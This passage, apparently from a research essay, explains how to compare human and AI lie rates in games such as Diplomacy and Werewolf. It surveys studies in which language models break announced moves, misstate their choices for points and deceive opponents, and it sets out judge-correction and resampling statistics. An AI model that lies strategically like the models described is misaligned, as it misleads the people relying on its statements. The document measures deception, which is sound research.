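GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements two thirds of the time on average, with rates of 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game, whatever the number of players. Its explanations also suggest that it was ignoring the announcement. Ignoring the announcement would produce average rates near two thirds, like those of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

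Qwen3-30B's low rate is not clear evidence of honesty either. In a game about shared effort, it stuck to its announcement in about 80% of scenarios even though it could have earned more without harming anyone, possibly because it tends to repeat a number from the prompt. One of its recorded lies also looks like a slip or a recording error. The model explains at length why it should keep its promise and catch no fish, but the recorded catch is five.

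Across all nine models, about half of the explanations never mention the announcement, and in about one in six the model either openly acknowledges the broken promise or reasons strategically about it. The researchers had asked for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed that it was departing from its announcement without mentioning it.

### Counting lies only where they were possible

How often a player can gain by breaking an announcement depends on the game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* handles this with an opportunity-based rate:

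$$\text{opportunity-based rate} = \frac{\text{lies of a given kind}}{\text{scenarios where that kind of lie was possible}}$$

The researchers sort the lies into four kinds according to who benefits, assuming that the other players do what they announced. A selfish lie, for example, earns the player more and leaves the group worse off. In the Public Goods game, players put tokens into a pool that benefits everyone. A player always earns more by contributing less than announced, which is impossible after announcing a contribution of zero. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill, and a selfish lie is possible only for someone who announced the cheap dish. The table shows the results for two models in three-player games. The counts are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

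| Model and game | Scenarios | Selfish lie possible | Selfish lies | Share of all scenarios | Opportunity-based rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Public Goods | 66 | 55 | 55 | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5, Diner's Dilemma | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Public Goods | 66 | 55 | 28 | 42% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Diner's Dilemma | 6 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 67% |

GPT-5 took every opportunity to act selfishly in both games, though it looks more selfish in the first if we divide by all scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks more selfish in one game if we divide by all scenarios and in the other if we divide by opportunities, although the second game has only three opportunities.

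Averaged over models, games and group sizes, the opportunity-based rate was 72.9% for lies that helped the player without hurting the group and 38.4% for selfish lies. It was 27.7% for lies that helped the group but not the player, and 19.3% for lies that helped neither. The four rates needn't add up to 100% because a single scenario can allow several kinds of lie.

A similar rate for human Diplomacy players would be their lies divided by the messages in which a lie could have helped them. The denominator is easy to calculate in games with fish or tokens, but in Diplomacy someone would have to judge what a player stood to gain from lying in each message.

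### Messages that the models wrote themselves

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, let models write their own messages, which makes the word "lie" fit better. A model secretly chose A or B, then wrote to the other player, who chose next. In the main game, the model earned 20 points if the two choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they didn't. A model that had chosen A could gain by writing "I've decided to choose B", since an opponent who believed this would choose A. The models were instructed to earn as many points as possible, with no mention of deception.

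A person and another language model each sorted the messages by the choice announced in them. The person didn't know which condition each message came from. A second person settled most of the disagreements between the two. A trial counted as misrepresentation only if the message named a choice that the model had not made.

All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and the highest rate in the main game was about 50%. Taylor and Bergen note that a perfectly rational player would lie about half the time in this game, because if it always lied, the opponent could reverse every message. But a model that named A or B at random would also misstate its choice half the time.

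The researchers varied the incentives to test whether the models misrepresented their choices strategically or at random. When the points were always zero, 11 of the 18 models did so significantly less often than in the main game. Eleven also did so less often when the opponent had already chosen and a lie could no longer work. Random errors would not vary with the incentives in this way. Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced the rate for eight of them. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choice entirely, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate.

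Taylor and Bergen had no human players either. They point out that most experiments with people have participants choose from a fixed list of messages instead of writing their own. In the human sender-receiver games described earlier, 51% of senders sent the false message. The similarity to the models' peak of about 50% means little, because the receivers in those games didn't know how much either player stood to earn. What the other player knows can matter, since Llama 3 70B misrepresented its choice significantly less often in the main game when Taylor and Bergen told it explicitly what its opponent knew.

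Lying without permission also appears in longer games. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for resources, declare whom they would attack next, and then choose what to do. Some agents made deceptive declarations even when the researchers had not allowed them to lie. Explicit permission made deception more frequent, mainly through bluffs and diversions and less through the direct backstabbing that Diplomacy is known for. The baseline was a set of agents following fixed rules, so the experiment can't show how the models differ from people.

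### Comparing negotiation styles

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares models with people on a large scale, but only on their use of eight negotiation tactics. The tactics come from *It takes two to negotiate* (2023), for which Kokil Jaidka, Hansin Ahuja and Lynnette Ng paid online workers to label 11,366 messages from ten of the 2020 Diplomacy games. They are discussing moves, passing on information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts.

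The 2025 study used 1,000 negotiation rounds from human games on the website webDiplomacy. A model took one player's place and wrote a reply based on the state of the board and the conversation so far. A judge model then marked which tactics the reply contained. The researchers tested three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and Mistral's Magistral 24B.

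Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to that of the human players, and the R1-trained Llama's was furthest, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models differed from people in how they reassured the other player and shared personal thoughts. Their messages also lacked the teasing and sarcasm found in human messages.

The researchers measured how often people and models used words related to credibility, such as those about social ties and commitment. People scored 0.317, and the models scored between 0.455 and 0.630, roughly one and a half to two times as high.

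The researchers then trained each model further on 18,420 human messages from rounds in which the sender went on to gain supply centres. This brought the models' mix of tactics a little closer to the human one, with the clearest gains in rapport, compliments and apologies. The distance between the two mixes, where zero means identical, fell by 2.2 percentage points for the R1-trained Llama and by 0.7 for Magistral. Results for word types were mixed. Llama 3.1's use of credibility words moved closer to people's, from 0.455 to 0.438, but the other two models moved slightly away.

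Training also made the models commit themselves more. Before training, the R1-trained Llama mostly wrote warm messages about the alliance. Afterwards it more often proposed specific moves and promised to carry them out. People often hedge, for example by promising only to check something later. If a model makes definite promises more often than a person does, it can break more promises per message even if it keeps the same share of them.

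These labels could still help researchers study lying. Jaidka and colleagues labelled the same messages that players had marked as true or false in 2020, so researchers could calculate how often people's apologies, compliments or proposed moves were lies. Applying those rates to the tactics in a model's messages would show how many lies to expect from people who negotiated with the same mix of tactics, but not whether the model lied.

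## How to compare a human lie rate with an AI lie rate

The human and AI rates in this table run from under 1% to 100%, and hardly any two of them measure the same thing.

| Players and study | Unit counted | Who labels | What counts as a lie | Deception assigned or chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2020 Diplomacy games, Peskov and colleagues | Message | Sender | A message the sender calls a lie | Chosen | 4.9% |
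| People writing to people in the 24 Cicero games, Wongkamjan and colleagues | Message | Sender | Anything that feels deceptive | Chosen | 2.0% |
| People writing to Cicero, same games | Message | Sender | Anything that feels deceptive | Chosen | 5.3% |
| People, same games | Message | Program that checks orders | A promised move missing from the orders | Chosen | 1.3% |
| Cicero, same games | Message | Program that checks orders | A promised move missing from the orders | Chosen | 0.6% |
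| Students keeping diaries, DePaulo and colleagues | Social interaction | Speaker | Any intentional attempt to mislead | Chosen | 0.31 lies |
| People in sender-receiver games, Gerlach and colleagues | Message | Researchers, from the payoffs | A false message | Chosen | 51% |
| Mafia members, people and GPT-4o, Kao and colleagues | Message | Role | Everything the player writes | Assigned | 100% by definition |
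| Werewolves in WOLF, Agarwal and colleagues | Statement | Speaker | Includes omission and misdirection | Assigned | 76% (31% of turns in the abstract) |
| Werewolves in Triadic Werewolf, Mittal | Statement | Speaker | Includes omission and misdirection | Assigned | 97% |
| Villagers in Triadic Werewolf, Mittal | Statement | Speaker | Includes omission and misdirection | Chosen, with little to gain | 3% |
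| Four models in Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues | Promise | Judge | A promise the next orders don't keep | Chosen | 34–51% |
| Nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Scenario | Comparison with the announced move | Departing from an announcement the researchers wrote | Chosen | 56.6% |
| 18 models, Taylor and Bergen | Message | A person and a language model | Naming a choice the model had not made | Chosen | Up to about 50% |
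| Informed models in *Four Bridges*, Casey and colleagues | Run | Researchers' categories | Includes keeping quiet | Chosen | 73% |

Only the two rows on broken commitments give rates for people and an AI system in the same games by the same method. Even there, the result depends on which denominator the researcher uses.

### What to divide by

In the 24 labelled games, Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per seat as people did.

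| | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per seat | 107 | 205 |
| Broken commitments detected | 98 | 130 |
| Broken commitments per 100 messages | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Broken commitments per seat | 1.4 | 1.3 |

People broke commitments twice as often as Cicero per message, but about equally often per seat. Both calculations are correct. The rate per message estimates how likely the next message is to contain a promise that the sender won't keep, and the rate per seat estimates how many such promises a player makes in a game. Someone deciding whether to trust one message needs the first rate, while someone deciding whether to play against Cicero at all might care more about the second.

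The same thing happens with persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people and Cicero both tried to change another player's plans in about 8% of their messages. Because Cicero sent more messages, that comes to roughly 16 attempts per Cicero seat, compared with 9 per human seat.

Small talk lowers a rate per message, and long messages raise it because they have more room for a lie. In the Mafia games that Kao and colleagues compared, a GPT-4o message had about 110 words and a human one about 6. Suppose that every stretch of six words had a 1% chance of containing a lie, whoever wrote it. Then 1% of the human messages would contain a lie, but the figure for GPT-4o, whose messages are about 18 times as long, would be

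$$1 - 0.99^{18} \approx 17\%$$

No single unit solves all of these problems, so the practical answer is to publish the counts of lies, messages, words, promises and seats, from which other researchers can calculate the rates they need.

### Who had to deceive

In Werewolf, players with the Werewolf role lose if they admit it. Agarwal and colleagues also instructed models playing Werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the others, and models playing Villagers to be open and cooperative. A model that misleads people after reading such a prompt is following instructions as well as responding to its role's incentives, though Agarwal and colleagues write that deception in their games "emerges naturally from role incentives". The model's lie rate therefore mostly reflects how thoroughly it played its assigned role.

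Diplomacy players can get through a whole game without lying, and some try to. The 4.9% lie rate is low partly because it includes thousands of occasions when a player could have lied and chose not to, whereas a Werewolf has almost no such choice. Comparing that rate with 76% or 97% would therefore compare chosen lies with required ones.

Villagers aren't a good match for Diplomacy players either. They seldom gain anything by lying, so they should lie much less often than Diplomacy players, who sometimes have a good reason to. The 3% lie rate for Villagers in Triadic Werewolf is therefore not reassuring, even though it is close to the human Diplomacy rate. The natural human comparison for a model in the Werewolf role is a person in that role with the same instructions.

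Instructions can also change the rate when the role stays the same. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had language models talk in pairs, for example as a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house, and the buyer. They gave one model in each pair no instruction about honesty, told it to deceive, or told it to get the best result it could. Telling models to deceive raised their deceptiveness by as much as 31% over the baseline. Telling them to get the best result made them mislead less in a bargaining game, but could make them mislead more where the goal was vaguer.

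The players in the 2020 Diplomacy study read a definition of lying, knew that lying was allowed, and could win $10 for successful lies. A model compared with them should get equivalent instructions. A prompt that describes the model as a ruthless strategist would make lying something like an assigned role instead of a choice.

Even players with the same rules and instructions can have different reasons to lie. In the 24 games, people playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, while Cicero finished with 7.9. For Turkey, the averages were 1.1 and 6.9. A player with one centre left may lie to survive, or may have so little to offer that lying wouldn't help. People also played some countries more often than others, with 14 games as France and only five as England.

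The other players also affect the lie rate, since people lied more often to Cicero than to each other. A model playing against six copies of itself could lie at a different rate from a person playing against people simply because the opponents differ. If researchers can identify when a lie would have helped the player, a rate based on those opportunities adjusts for part of this difference.

### Correcting a judge's count

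Researchers often take an AI lie rate from a judge, whereas the best human rates come from the senders' own labels. A judge misses some lies and flags some true messages, so researchers have to correct its count before comparing it with sender labels.

Two numbers describe how well a judge works. Its sensitivity is its hit rate, and its specificity is 1 minus its false-alarm rate. The formula given earlier for the share of messages that human receivers suspect works for a judge too. Solving it for the true lie rate gives the correction:

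$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for missed cases and false alarms in medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction for language models that act as judges.

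Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 14% of an AI system's messages. All these numbers are invented. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.9 - 1}{0.6 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.5} = 8\%$$

Counting messages gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 messages, 80 would be lies, and the judge would flag 48 of those lies. It would also flag 92 of the 920 true messages. About two thirds of its 140 flags would be wrong.

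The same judge would flag many human messages too. If 4.9% of the messages were lies, it would flag

$$0.049 \times 0.6 + 0.951 \times 0.1 \approx 12\%$$

The corrected lie rates are 8% for the AI system and 4.9% for people, so the AI system lied about 1.6 times as often. Comparing the judge's 14% for the AI system with the senders' 4.9% would make the ratio look like about three. Running the judge on both sets of messages gives 14% and 12%, which understates the difference. Using the same judge on both is the better of these two shortcuts, because it puts the rates in the right order if the judge makes the same errors on both sets.

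### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every error in the numbers above it. If $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $f$ the flagged rate, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ the sensitivity and specificity, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

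Here $n$ is the number of AI messages, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of true messages and lies used to test the judge. With 5,000 AI messages and a judge tested on 950 true messages and 50 lies, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The estimate of 8% then has a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4% to 12.6%, which easily includes the human rate of 4.9%. Testing the judge on all 17,289 messages of the 2020 dataset would narrow the interval to between about 5.8% and 10.2%. Both calculations treat every message as an independent observation, which makes the intervals too narrow.

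Lee and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with a budget for human labels should use them to measure a judge's accuracy or to label the AI system's output directly. Their formula favours the judge most when about half of the outputs are positive. Lies are rare, so the judge compares poorly with direct labelling. At a lie rate of 5%, it would have to classify about 96% of lies and 96% of true messages correctly before measuring it was a better use of the labels.

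That advice assumes that human labels are correct, which is reasonable for wrong answers in arithmetic but much less so for lies. In the Cicero games, the experts missed nearly all of the lies that players admitted to. Hiring more experts to label an AI system's messages would give a more precise estimate of how often experts notice lies. Sender labels are the only human data that come close to the truth about lying, which makes the labelled games useful for testing judges.

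### A judge that flagged nearly half of the human messages

In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues needed a baseline for their own lie-detecting program, so they gave Llama 3.1 8B messages from the 2020 games and asked whether each was truthful or deceptive. They also gave the model the board positions, the conversation, and the orders that Cicero would have predicted for the sender.

It flagged 45.5% of the 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies.

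| | Judge flagged it | Judge did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender marked it a lie** | about 43 | about 37 | 80 |
| **Sender marked it true** | 412 | 508 | 920 |
| **Total** | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

The published sensitivity is 0.551, which fits 43 lies caught out of 78 better than 43 out of 80, so the researchers probably left two lies out of the scoring. The specificity is about 0.55. Flagging 45.5% of messages at random would have caught 36 lies, only seven fewer than the judge caught. The judge's skill score ($d'$) is about 0.26, compared with 0.77 for the human receivers in the test games, who didn't have Cicero's predictions to help them.

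Cicero's predictions seem to have done more harm than good. The judge tended to treat any difference between a message and a prediction as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. In one case, France truthfully described a supporting move and asked for help in Spain. The judge misread Cicero's prediction that a French army in Munich would stay where it was as an attack on Germany that contradicted the message.

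The judge also flagged 41.3% of the messages from Meta's Diplomacy games, which have no sender labels. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\frac{0.413 + 0.552 - 1}{0.551 + 0.552 - 1} \approx -34\%$$

The estimated lie rate comes out negative, which is impossible, because the judge flagged only 41.3% of messages. With a specificity of 0.55, it should flag about 45% even if nobody lies. Either its specificity was higher on Meta's games or a measured figure was slightly off by chance. In both cases the estimate is very sensitive to small errors, because J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is only about 0.1, so each percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by nearly ten.

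The researchers' own program is better for this purpose. It caught only 23.8% of the lies, but it wrongly flagged just one of the 920 true messages, and when about 95% of messages are true, a judge's false alarms distort the estimated lie rate far more than the lies it misses. On Meta's games it flagged 1.4% of messages, which the correction turns into a lie rate of about 5.5%. Human reviewers who compared the flagged messages with the players' orders confirmed only 72.7% of them, so false alarms were probably more common than in the first test. Counting only the confirmed flags gives a lie rate of 4.3%. Both estimates are rough but believable.

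### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the judge flags lies more often than true messages, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes explicit. If the judge flags lies only slightly more often, the estimates are too unstable to use. The Llama judge is an extreme case of this problem.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that check AI agents handling transactions, also concludes that a flagged rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate if the judge has low sensitivity. The paper warns that its sensitivity of roughly 0.2 can't be used to correct a rate per turn, because it is the share of failure patterns the judge recognised, not the share of faulty turns it recognised. Similarly, researchers can't use a judge's success at picking out Mafia members from whole transcripts to correct its count of deceptive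 messages.

The most important failure in comparing people with AI systems is harder to notice, and it comes from assuming that a judge measured on human messages makes the same errors on AI messages. Lee and colleagues show that the formula works well when the two sets of messages have different lie rates, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They mention that length and style might influence a judge, and AI messages often differ from human ones in both.

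In the invented example, the judge had a specificity of 0.9 on human messages. Suppose its specificity is only 0.86 on the AI system's messages because their polished tone makes it more likely to flag them. It would then flag 14% of them even if the system never lied, and the formula, with specificity set at 0.9, would give a lie rate of 8%. The four-point drop in specificity would account for the whole difference between the AI system and the people.

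*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a real comparison. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and judges marked the answers right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with a single set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

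Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points. Adjusting the judge's average by its average error on a labelled sample from the same model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison.

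Following this advice for lies requires AI messages whose honesty is already known, which are scarce. One source is a system whose plans researchers can log, such as Cicero. Researchers can also give a model a fixed plan and have it write some messages that describe the plan truthfully and others that misstate it. Lies written on instruction may be easier or harder to judge than spontaneous ones, but these messages would at least show whether the judge labels messages as lies because of the AI system's style.

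### Which automatic measures agree with people

A judge's errors depend partly on the question it has to answer. Abdulhai and colleagues tested several questions on the same conversations. The models played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker asking for a donation, or one of two bargainers dividing up a set of items. Twenty human annotators rated 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The researchers calculated the correlation between the human ratings and each of five automatic measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

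| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that a judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of the speaker's turns that a judge calls false | 0.609 |
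| Deception rating | Judge's average score for each turn, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

For the two belief measures, a language model estimates what the listener thinks about each relevant fact, such as whether the house has a garage. The judges knew the true facts, which made their job much easier than judging Diplomacy messages.

The measures that look at the listener did better than those that look at the speaker's words. That is plausible because a seller can mislead a buyer with statements that are all true. But with only 60 conversations, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1, so the order of neighbouring measures is uncertain. Deceptive regret's second place is also odd, since it doesn't distinguish between a listener who learns the truth and one who is misled. Perhaps the speakers who changed their listeners' minds most were usually the ones who misled them.

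The more serious limit for comparing lie rates is that a correlation ignores the overall level. A judge that flagged three times as many turns as it should in every conversation would still have a correlation of 1 with a perfect judge. The study therefore supports using belief misalignment to rank conversations, but doesn't show that any of the measures gives the right rate.

The paper's best-known figure is that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default. This matches the average deception count over the four tasks, so it is probably the share of turns a judge flagged, without correction for the judge's errors. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate would be about 32%. If both were 0.8, it would be 10%. The 43% reported for models trained on human feedback is even harder to compare with a lie rate, because it appears to be an average belief misalignment,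 which is a distance between beliefs and facts.

Researchers could fairly easily get a human baseline for two of these tasks, the charity appeal and the bargaining game. Both come from earlier studies in which people talked to each other, so the same judge could evaluate those conversations too.

### Twelve games are not 17,289 observations

If the 17,289 messages in the 2020 dataset were independent, like coin tosses, a lie rate of 4.9% would have a standard error of

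$$\sqrt{\frac{0.049 \times 0.951}{17{,}289}} \approx 0.16 \text{ percentage points}$$

and a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 5.2%. On that reckoning, an AI system that lied in 6% of its messages would clearly lie more than people.

But the messages come from only twelve games. A player who decides to betray an ally may send eight lies in an evening, all reflecting that one decision. We would learn a lot about one of these games from another thousand of its messages, but little about how people in general play.

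A standard way to allow for this is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Fiedler advises resampling at the unit that matches the design of the evaluation. For Diplomacy, that unit is the game. Each conversation in the released *diplomacy data* files has a game number, so the procedure is simple:

1. Draw twelve games at random from the twelve, putting each one back after drawing it. Some games will appear two or three times and others not at all.
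2. Pool all the messages from the drawn games and calculate the lie rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 rates and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the lie rates in twelve games of equal length were 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%, an average of 4.9%. Resampling whole games would give an interval of about 3.6% to 6.3% for that average, roughly four times as wide as the interval calculated by treating messages as independent. The AI system that lied in 6% of its messages would fall inside the wider interval but outside the narrower one.

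Even this interval is probably too narrow. The bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with only a dozen units, and some people played in more than one of the 2020 games, so the games aren't fully independent. Resampling by person would help with the second problem, but it requires a record of who played each seat.

The same caution applies to a judge's error rates. The 1,000 messages used to test the Llama judge contained 80 lies, while a random sample of the whole dataset would contain about 49. The two test games had a lie rate of 8.4%, so many of the 1,000 messages may have come from them. If so, the judge's sensitivity mostly measures how well it detects lies in those two games.

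When people and an AI system play in the same games, the researcher should resample whole games, with all their players, and calculate the difference between the two lie rates in each resample. Resampling the people's games and the AI system's games separately would ignore that both faced the same opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues report error bars of one standard deviation over 24 games. Those bars show how much individual games differ, and the standard error of the 24-game average is only about a fifth as large.

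The spread between games also affects how many games a comparison needs. If games vary as much as the invented ones, and people and the AI system play in separate games, a researcher would need about a dozen games on each side for an 80% chance of telling a lie rate of 8% from one of 4.9%. Telling 6% from 4.9% would take about 80 games on each side. Adding messages to the existing games would barely help.

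### A specification for a fair comparison

A study in Diplomacy could meet these requirements with methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. Seat people and the AI system in the same games, with countries drawn at random and the same mix of opponents for both.
2. Give everyone the same instructions. Lying is allowed, nobody has to lie, and any prize for lying is the same.
3. Have people label each message when they send it. Log the AI system's plan before each of its messages, so that its promises can be checked against what it meant to do at the time.
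4. Run one judge on every message without telling it who wrote which. Measure its sensitivity and specificity separately on human and AI messages, and drop the corrected comparison if they differ much or if either J is close to zero.
5. Count broken commitments in the same way for both sides, as a check that doesn't depend on labels.
6. Publish lies per message, per promise and per seat, together with the raw counts and the judge's uncorrected rates.
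7. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference by resampling whole games, including the games used to measure the judge.
8. Decide the number of games in advance from the smallest difference that would matter.
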